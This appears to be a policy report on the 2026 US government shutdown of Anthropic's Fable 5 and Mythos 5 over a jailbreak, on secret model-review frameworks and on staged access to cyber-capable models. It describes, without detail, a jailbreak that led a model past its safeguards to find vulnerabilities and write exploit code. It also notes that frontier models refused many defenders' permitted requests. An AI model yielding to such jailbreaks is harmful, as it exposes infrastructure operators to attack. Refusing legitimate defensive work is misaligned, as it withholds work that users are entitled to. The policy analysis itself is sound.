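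Lawmakers can choose what triggers a full review. Suppose a short test that costs almost nothing picks ten of the 100 models for that review, and the dangerous one is among them. The review still prevents $50 billion of expected harm, but it now delays only nine safe models, which costs $4.5 billion. Even if the short test misses the dangerous model half the time, the full review prevents $25 billion of expected harm for less than $5 billion of delay. A good trigger therefore makes licensing worthwhile even when the risk is much lower.

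Officials may worry more about approving a dangerous model than about delaying a useful one. If they approve a model that helps to black out a city, everybody will know who approved it, but patients will probably never find out that a delayed model would have sped up a cancer drug. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the drug law Congress passed after thalidomide kept useful drugs from patients. The number of new drugs fell by more than half, and he estimated that patients lost more from missing drugs than they gained from avoiding bad ones. Other researchers have disputed how much of the fall the law caused.

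An AI licensing authority could make both mistakes easier to see by publishing how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how many it held back. After a few years, those figures would also give lawmakers a better estimate of how many frontier models are dangerous.

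## What happened when the US government controlled the release of models in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for more than two weeks and asked OpenAI to hold back the public release of another model. Officials didn't finish the government's own system for reviewing models until August, and they had still not published it by mid-October. The government may have had good reasons for acting in June, but it has given the public very little evidence to judge them by.

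### An order that disclaimed licensing

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations for defensive use. President Trump had come to office promising to free AI from government constraints. By early May, his White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

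Executive Order 14409 followed on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified test of models' hacking skills and decide how well a model must do on it to count as a covered frontier model. By the same deadline, they had to work with developers to design the voluntary process that would give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model. The administration had first planned on 90 days' access, and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* cites reports that the shorter period was critical to calming the industry.

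The order sets no limit on how long trusted partners may have exclusive access to a model after the 30 days. Just Security pointed out that the government and a developer could restrict the model to those partners indefinitely.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence, but it does not promise that developers will never need one. A later clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department already had power over exports, and used it ten days later.

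### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

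*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking skills of every frontier model, including models from Anthropic's competitors.

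On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. By 10 pm Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

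### How an export rule became an off switch

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can privately tell a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular item. BIS does not have to publish the letter, so a new restriction can begin within hours.

Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a deemed export. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. Anthropic therefore had to keep Fable 5 from a French student in Boston and from its own French engineers in San Francisco, as well as from everyone in France.

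Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because an address shows roughly where a computer is but not the user's nationality. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately.

Even a good check would have left Anthropic exposed. If 100 million of Fable 5's users were foreign persons and a hastily built filter blocked 99% of them, one million would still have got through, and the government could have treated each one's access as an unlicensed export. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic did describe Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. With a few weeks' notice, the company could perhaps have asked Americans to prove their status and kept serving them.

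Lutnick eased the problem two weeks later with a letter of 26 June that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to named organisations without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic now had to know only which organisation a user worked for, which is much easier than checking passports. Fable 5 stayed offline because the letter did not change the restrictions on it.

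### Was access to a model an export at all?

Before June, the US government had never applied export controls to an AI model or its use, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lawyers quickly questioned whether it could. A Fable 5 user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls.

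Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to Fable probably isn't a "release" of technology, which a deemed export requires. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to receiving it. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in specified countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from all countries.

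The government's best answer is probably distillation, in which a rival asks a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers let somebody copy much of a model's ability, giving access is similar to transferring the model. But in a similar case, engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, and the export rules still don't count giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export.

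Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June. It argued that no law allowed the order and that Congress would have to clearly authorise such a power (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). No court had stopped the order when Lutnick lifted it a week later.

Before the shutdown, Just Security predicted that courts would immediately frustrate any compulsory permit system that had no plausible basis in law. That may still be true of a permanent system, but an emergency order can achieve its purpose in days, while a lawsuit usually takes months.

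### The terms of the return

On 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public on 1 July. Some accounts therefore describe an 18-day shutdown and others a 19-day one.

Lutnick attached conditions. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government, DW reported, citing a letter seen by Reuters. According to an analysis for the Atlantic Council, the company also agreed to coordinate on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also announced that it would give officials earlier access to its most capable models, assign technical staff to work alongside government testers and supply computing power for government research.

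Some of these commitments have little to do with the jailbreak. Anthropic dealt with that problem by training a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also made promises about future models, which the government could not have required under the June order because the order made all such cooperation voluntary. Lutnick described a goal much broader than computer security. He wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

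The new filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find and repair flaws in their own software.

### The case for the shutdown

The government published no statement of its reasons, so they have to be pieced together from testimony, social-media posts and leaks. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, gave the fullest official account at a congressional budget hearing in July. He said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member asked whether BIS had done the evaluation, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to S&P Global (2026).

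Lutnick's letter came a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. If the evaluation dealt with Amazon's jailbreak, it was very quick, though it could have drawn on earlier work, because Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

The security argument for acting quickly is reasonable. Anthropic had said that models like Mythos were too dangerous for the public, and only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from those abilities. Amazon's researchers found a gap in the safeguards within days of the launch, and officials could not know whether a foreign intelligence service would soon find a bigger one. A temporary shutdown is expensive and inconvenient, but a successful attack on a bank or a power grid could do irreversible damage.

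Anthropic's own publicity strengthened this argument. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought the company had described its product as a weapon so often that the government came to believe it.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the export controls. The NSA was already pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials had learned that Anthropic was giving Mythos to about 50 organisations that were not on a list the government had approved. They suspected that one of these organisations, a South Korean telecommunications company, had links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company soon after the government asked it to. If the report is right, Amazon's discovery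 gave officials an opportunity to impose controls that some of them already wanted.

### Anthropic's reply

One of the two arguments in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, because other models on sale could do the same work. Anthropic later said that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It also said that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the code that exploited one of those vulnerabilities.

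If these results are right, the order kept foreigners from using Fable 5 for something they could do with a Chinese model. But Anthropic ran the tests and had an interest in the result. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported the company in an open letter, which makes its account more credible, though a letter can't replace an independent test.

The argument also does not address part of the government's worry, which was that Amazon's technique, even if harmless in itself, might have shown how to find a better one. Anthropic replied that testers had spent thousands of hours in total on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. However, it expected people to find universal jailbreaks eventually.

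Anthropic also argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, nearly every release by every developer would be stopped, because nobody knows how to build a model that resists every jailbreak. The government did not recall GPT-5.5, possibly because the model behind Fable 5's safeguards was more dangerous, or possibly because officials treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI. Outsiders cannot tell which without a published standard.

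The second explanation is plausible because the administration and Anthropic were already fighting in court over the Pentagon's use of the company's models. Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe models through a clear process set out in law, but that this order did not follow one.

### What is on the record

The two sides disagree about the hours before the order. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that officials gave no sign of treating Fable 5 as a national security threat before they set a 90-minute deadline. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the administration had spent hours begging the company to cooperate and turned to export controls only as "a last resort", according to the Atlantic Council analysis. Both accounts could be true if the begging and the deadline happened on the same afternoon. It would still be unclear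 whether Anthropic refused a reasonable request or disputed that there was a problem to fix.

Trump's role is also uncertain. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that he approved the decision.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Commerce imposed the licence requirement on 12 June and ended it on 30 June | Anthropic's public statements and copies of Lutnick's letters |
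| Amazon researchers found the jailbreak | Anthropic |
| Jassy told Bessent about it | Unnamed sources; Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns |
| Anthropic got a 90-minute deadline | An unnamed source familiar with Anthropic |
| Anthropic would not cooperate | An unnamed White House official |
| Trump approved the order | A Wall Street Journal report |
| The NSA wanted controls before the launch | A Washington Post report |
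| Other departments did not formally review the decision | Kessler, in testimony to Congress |
| Other models could do what the jailbreak unlocked | Anthropic's own tests and an open letter from security specialists |

Amazon has not confirmed Jassy's conversation. A spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Amazon's stake in Anthropic makes deliberate sabotage less likely, because investors rarely gain when a company's best product is taken off the market. But Amazon was a partner with privileged access to Anthropic's models, and its chief executive could reach the Treasury secretary within a day. A university researcher who found the same jailbreak would probably have reported it to Anthropic and got no response from the government. Rasser sees this as a form of regulatory capture, because one company's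 private, unverified claim led to a public decision.

### GPT-5.6 and a request that worked

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it gave a preview that day to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It said the government had asked it to do this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the delay "bad news" and said the company was working with officials to release the model to everyone as quickly as possible.

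The administration cleared a broad launch around 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The restricted period lasted roughly two weeks. Axios reported that OpenAI complained such reviews were not sustainable.

This intervention was much milder than the one against Anthropic. OpenAI knew what officials wanted before the launch, so no customer lost a product already in use. A partial release also let the government and the first users look for problems while few people had access. But the review process the June order had called for was not due for another five weeks. Officials had not announced any threshold that GPT-5.6 had crossed, and neither OpenAI nor its customers could look up when the delay had to end.

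### A finished framework that nobody published

An official said in early August that the administration had finished the framework on time, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say what was in the framework, who had read it or when companies would start using it.

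In September, groups from the left and the right asked the administration to publish its framework for testing AI models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview they gave to companies. A small developer could therefore be subject to a rule it had not seen but its largest competitors had. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models it covered and whether a developer in the programme could still share a model with a foreign government.

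Outsiders also find it hard to tell when officials have used the framework. Unless someone explains the reason, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6, a gradual release looks the same whether the developer planned it or an official asked for it. OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted access at first. Either company might have chosen a gradual release for its own reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April.

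### Is a voluntary review really a licence?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now runs a de facto licensing system. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it. In the Center's view, no single step created a licence, but the steps together have the same effect. Adam Conner, who wrote the analysis, also wrote the October article on the framework's open questions.

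Kessler supplied some of the best evidence for this argument. When a member of Congress asked him what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, he replied that developers who ignore the process in the June order now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. That is close to a public warning that refusal could lead to an export order. An article carried by Mondaq had already said, more cautiously, that a developer that declined might face national security scrutiny.

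It is harder to show that OpenAI acted out of fear. After the order against Anthropic, the company delayed GPT-5.6 by two weeks, and the Center considers it certain that OpenAI had taken note of the order. That seems likely, but OpenAI may have had other reasons to accept the delay. It also wanted good relations with the government, and in June it said it would push for compulsory testing of advanced models.

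The government's control also lacks the main benefit of a licence, which protects the company that holds it because officials need grounds to revoke it. Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks before it released Fable 5, but that did not protect it three days after the release. Developers therefore have to wait for permission, the main burden of a licence, without that protection.

Opponents of regulation have also been critical. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected speech. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with court review. It also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration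 might have done the same. Both organisations object to a power without published limits, though they disagree about how much the government should regulate AI.

Members of Congress raised a similar objection. In a letter of 18 June, released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they called the order a significant new use of export controls with consequences for the whole American AI industry. Kessler told the July hearing that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

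### Five questions for the reviewers

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) proposed a way to judge the framework even while it is secret. She accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release, but asks whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could find out what the review covers, how long it lasts, who gets access, how to challenge a decision and what the public will learn. The record from June to October is poor on four of these questions. The fifth, who gets access, needs a separate discussion.

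A developer could not have known which models the government would restrict. In June there was no threshold, and since August the threshold has been classified. De Mooy points out that export rules have long been clearer. For example, they specified the key length at which encryption software needed a licence, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. A clear threshold is harder to set for AI, because a programmer chooses a key length but has to test a model to learn how well it can hack. The government could still publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, such as breaking into a defended company network without human help.

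The time limits were also unclear. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic applied "until further notice". The June order mentions up to 30 days, but De Mooy notes that the GPT-5.6 review left it unclear when that period starts, what justifies an extension and what happens at the end. She wants a model's release to go ahead by default when the time runs out, unless the government names a law that lets it continue the restriction and explains why. The American AI Security Act would also let a release go ahead automatically after a missed deadline.

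She would limit reviewers to five outcomes and require written reasons for each decision. They could clear a model, clear it with conditions, allow a limited release, delay it for a fixed period to gather evidence, or restrict it under a named law. Anthropic's models went through several of these outcomes in 18 days, from a full restriction to a limited release of Mythos 5 and then a general return with conditions. Officials could evidently use milder measures, but they started with the harshest one. They could have asked for a filter against the technique while Fable 5 stayed online, or limited its hacking-related functions until Anthropic had built one.

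Anthropic had no published route of appeal. In his letter, Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence, but not how to show that the restriction was a mistake. The June order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. Anthropic was already suing over the Pentagon's decision, so it was willing to fight the government, but talks probably offered a quicker way to get its product back. Even then its position was not secure, because Lutnick reserved the right in the 26 June letter to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

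Most of what the public knows came from Anthropic, journalists and one congressional hearing. Days after the June order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. De Mooy wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, and to give prompt notice of any restriction. She would keep specific technical findings secret. Under that rule, the government could have withheld Amazon's technique in June but would have had to state its reasons for the shutdown. The next developer to receive such a letter would have had some idea of what to fix.

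## Who gets a restricted model first, and who chooses them?

So far, developers have usually chosen who gets a restricted model first, though in June 2026 the US government began to approve some of their choices. Early access went mainly to big technology companies and organisations that maintain widely used software. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish some of their selection criteria, but neither company's rules describe an independent appeal process. The government had published no criteria by mid-October.

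Both companies use staged access, giving a model to some users before others. A model that finds a flaw in a program can help the owner repair it or help an intruder exploit it. If the owner gets the model first, they can repair some flaws before attackers can use the model to look for them.

### What a head start can achieve

Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that Anthropic announced in April, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an attacker could have used the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic described the flaw publicly after its maintainers had fixed it. SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release* reported that the first organisations to use the model found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a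 month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious flaws in a company's products and its engineers can fix 100 a month. If attackers get a similar model after six months, 400 flaws will still be unfixed. More engineers would help this company much more than a better model would. CyberScoop cites a joint report by three security organisations, which concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers would find flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

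A software fix can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. A hospital that installs updates slowly may therefore be in more danger just after its supplier releases a fix.

The head start ends when attackers get an equally capable model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. The head start can also end if someone gets past the safeguards on the developer's own public version, as Amazon's researchers partly did with Fable 5.

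Theft of the model's weights would permanently end the developer's control over access. A stolen password is less serious because the developer can close the account, but the risk of one grows with every member. If each member has a 0.1% chance of losing control of its access in a given month, the chance that at least one does is about 5% with 50 members and 18% with 200. Anthropic itself leaked a blog post about Mythos early through human error and a misconfigured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, but the model did not leak.

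### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. Many supply power, water, health care or communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

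Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new members, so outsiders could not check how it applied this test. Open-source maintainers could apply through an existing programme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that other organisations spent two months privately lobbying Anthropic.

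Anthropic moved towards open applications on 6 October, when it expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers. Existing Glasswing members go into the highest tier, Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires new applicants for that tier to show that they have authority to test systems such as power grids and to explain what they cannot do with the tier below. Running critical infrastructure is not enough by itself. Some early members therefore seem to have a place that they might not get by applying now.

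### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI relied on applications from the start. It introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February, and by April it planned to admit thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI said it wanted to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access". *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, an essay by an adviser who helped design Meta's Oversight Board, interprets this as a criticism of Anthropic's hand-picked list.

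Members do not all get the same abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that frontier models had been refusing many of defenders' requests. On 10 August, OpenAI created two tiers of access under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes some safeguards for everyday defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research.

Blue membership gives almost no extra access for the most sensitive work, but Red gives much more. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2% for Blue members. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95%.

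| Tier | Who may apply | Typical work | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, confirming flaws | Identity, nature of the work, account security |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Professional record, background checks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Test attacks on critical systems | Authority to test them, and why the lower tier is inadequate |
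| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Reviewing code, responding to attacks | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a hardware security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, advanced research | Stronger verification and a separate approval |

OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and its "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It sets no minimum for any of these factors, and the last could favour almost any large security company. A purchase alone does not guarantee access, and OpenAI's newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval.

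Smaller organisations can benefit indirectly. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names partners, including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, that use the models to protect their customers. In August, Anthropic also began offering Mythos 5's abilities through security companies, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

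### When the government helps to choose

Under the June White House executive order, developers may work with federal officials to select the trusted partners that get a covered frontier model early. The order does not specify who decides if developers and officials disagree, or give a rejected organisation grounds to sue.

Officials can improve the list of first users because they know things a developer does not, such as which applicant has hidden foreign owners or which water company supplies a military base. But choosing users jointly can cause confusion, as in the reported dispute over Mythos users whom the government had not approved. Anthropic had worked with the government on the expansion, so the two apparently understood their agreement differently.

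Officials may also have motives of their own. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute was concerned that the order is vague about how to choose partners. He also feared that the government could use its discretion against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic, when deciding which models to review. The government could also punish a customer by leaving it off a list of those given access.

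The order might also give more places to smaller organisations. A separate clause directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Few of these organisations could match Anthropic's estimate of 100 million people affected.

Officials have helped decide at least two lists of who gets access to a restricted model. The Commerce secretary's 26 June list for Mythos 5 covered more than 100 American organisations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026).

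The other list, of GPT-5.6's first users, went to the government but not to the public, according to CNA's *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Republic World's *OpenAI's New GPT-5.6 Models Are Here* reports that the government individually approved about 20 companies. If so, officials could veto each customer, a much stronger power than receiving a list.

### Access for allies

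Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, confirmed to BetaKit that the country's cybersecurity agency joined Glasswing in the June expansion (*Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*). SC Media, citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also joined.

Allies soon learned that this access was insecure. Days after Anthropic offered Glasswing members an upgrade to Mythos 5, the export order required a licence for any foreign user. The list of 26 June covered only American organisations, so it did not help allied agencies. BetaKit had observed that Canada depended on the will of an American company, and the export order showed that it also depended on the American government.

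The UK AI Security Institute gets some models early to test them, which may make those models safer for everyone. But this testing does not repair the software in British hospitals, and the hospitals' suppliers would need access themselves to do that. The unpublished American framework may also restrict early sharing with foreign governments.

The executive order does not mention allies. OpenAI has a separate Daybreak application for governments. In June, the company worried that government control of releases would keep models from international partners. The United States has its own reason to include allies, since American companies use software from foreign firms.

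### Dividing 100 places

In this invented example, a developer has 100 places and 200 applicants from five groups. It could rank the groups by how many people an attack on one organisation in the group would affect (systemic importance), by how many flaws they would miss without the model (need), or by how many of the flaws they could repair before attackers catch up.

| Group | Applicants | People affected by one attack | Flaws missed without the model | Flaws repaired in time |
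|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large banks | 30 | 20 million | 10% | 70% |
| Software vendors | 40 | 100 million | 30% | 80% |
| Rural hospitals | 60 | 50,000 | 70% | 5% |
| Open-source maintainers | 40 | 80 million | 60% | 40% |
| Foreign utilities | 30 | 5 million | 50% | 20% |

The developer then fills the places from the top of each ranking until none are left.

| Group | Places by systemic importance | Places by need | Places by ability to use the model |
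|---|---|---|---|
| Large banks | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Software vendors | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Rural hospitals | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Open-source maintainers | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Foreign utilities | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rural hospitals get 60 places or none, depending on the ranking. Foreign utilities never get any, although they do not come last on any measure.

Real programmes use versions of all three rankings. Anthropic's estimate for Glasswing members measures systemic importance. For its Red Team tier, Anthropic asks for certificates and past test reports, which are evidence of ability. The executive order's clause on rural hospitals and local utilities comes closest to ranking by need.

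A developer could combine the measures by multiplying them, which gives a rough number of people protected per place. A software vendor scores 100 million × 30% × 80%, or 24 million. An open-source maintainer scores 19.2 million, a bank 1.4 million, a foreign utility 500,000 and a rural hospital 1,750. This ranking matches the ranking by systemic importance, because the number of people affected varies 2,000-fold and the other measures vary much less.

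A good argument for admitting vendors and maintainers first is that their fixes also protect the organisations that use their software. A rural hospital writes little of its own software, so it benefits when the supplier of its patient-records system finds and fixes a flaw. If the hospital has too few staff to install the update, having its own access to the model would not help much either. It would probably gain more from a technician, or from a security company that already has access.

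A grant can also change the ranking. If it paid for enough engineers to raise a foreign utility's repair rate from 20% to 60%, the utility's score would triple to 1.5 million and it would overtake the banks. But an American agency that ignored harm abroad would give the utility a score of zero, however many engineers it had.

### Discretion or published criteria

Anthropic had good reasons to choose members by hand in April. A long selection process would have used up part of the head start. Some secrecy also protects the programme, since thieves could use a full membership list to see whose accounts are worth stealing. Officials who suspect an applicant of working for a foreign intelligence service may be unable to explain why without exposing a source.

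Published criteria are also easier to cheat. For example, Anthropic asks a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation for a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work, among other things. A spy agency willing to wait could probably arrange all three.

The case for discretion is weaker after the first few months. Anthropic now publishes what it looks for in organisations that write exploits, so it evidently did not need to keep all its criteria secret. Unwritten criteria favour organisations that know whom to lobby, and early access can be commercially valuable. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* warns that a badly designed Glasswing could become a cartel, with established companies tempted to keep competitors out.

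Applicants also need a way to appeal, because a company can misapply its own published criteria. An applicant that Anthropic turns down may apply again after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the second time. As with a licence, a small outside panel with security clearance could decide appeals quickly. The refusal could stand until the panel decides, since admitting a spy would do far more harm than keeping a bank waiting. Anthropic already lets applicants for its higher tiers use a lower tier during a review if they qualify for it.

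Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and the public sector, might eventually take over large security projects of this kind. Such a body could also hear the appeals. Under Anthropic's October rules, the company still makes the decisions, and it reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government.

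## How does each trust model affect competition?

Most trust models favour large developers, because tests, paperwork and delays use up a bigger share of a small company's money. Certification can also help small companies, since an unknown company needs proof of quality more than a famous one does. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on what the check costs and whether customers believe the result.

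### How concentrated is the market?

Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. In August 2026 he called competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He pointed to almost weekly releases from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. He declined to give a number when asked whether four or five major labs were enough.

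Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of companies' market shares. If four companies have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000. If the smallest company leaves and the others take over its customers in proportion to their own market shares, the index rises to about 3,580. If all those customers go to the largest company, the index rises to 3,800.

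The lowest possible Herfindahl-Hirschman index for a market with *n* companies is 10,000 / *n*, when all are the same size. If four labs served the whole market, the index would be at least 2,500, and with five it would be at least 2,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Companies can still compete fiercely above that line, because the index measures market shares at one moment and ignores how quickly customers switch.

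The result also depends on whether one counts revenue, requests or computing power. Suppose four developers earn 60%, 30%, 8% and 2% of the industry's revenue, which gives an index of 4,568. The fourth gives its model away and handles 30% of requests, while the others handle 35%, 25% and 10%, so the index by requests is only 2,850. These figures are invented, but the problem arises in practice because some developers publish models for free, and Google and Meta earn most of their money from other businesses. Counting computing power would instead show who is able to train the next model.

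Ferguson sees the bigger risk among suppliers. He worries that companies with monopolies in chips, energy or construction could squeeze AI developers, or that someone could buy control of a bottleneck. A safety certificate would not prevent either, and several competing labs could still depend on one supplier.

### The same bill for every company

A safety programme that costs $30 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $30 billion and 60% at one that earns $50 million. The table compares the programme with a level 1 audit at $600,000, the top of Brundage and colleagues' estimate.

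| Yearly revenue | Cost of a $30 million programme | Cost of a $600,000 audit |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 60% | 1.2% |
| $500 million | 6% | 0.12% |
| $5 billion | 0.6% | 0.012% |
| $30 billion | 0.1% | 0.002% |

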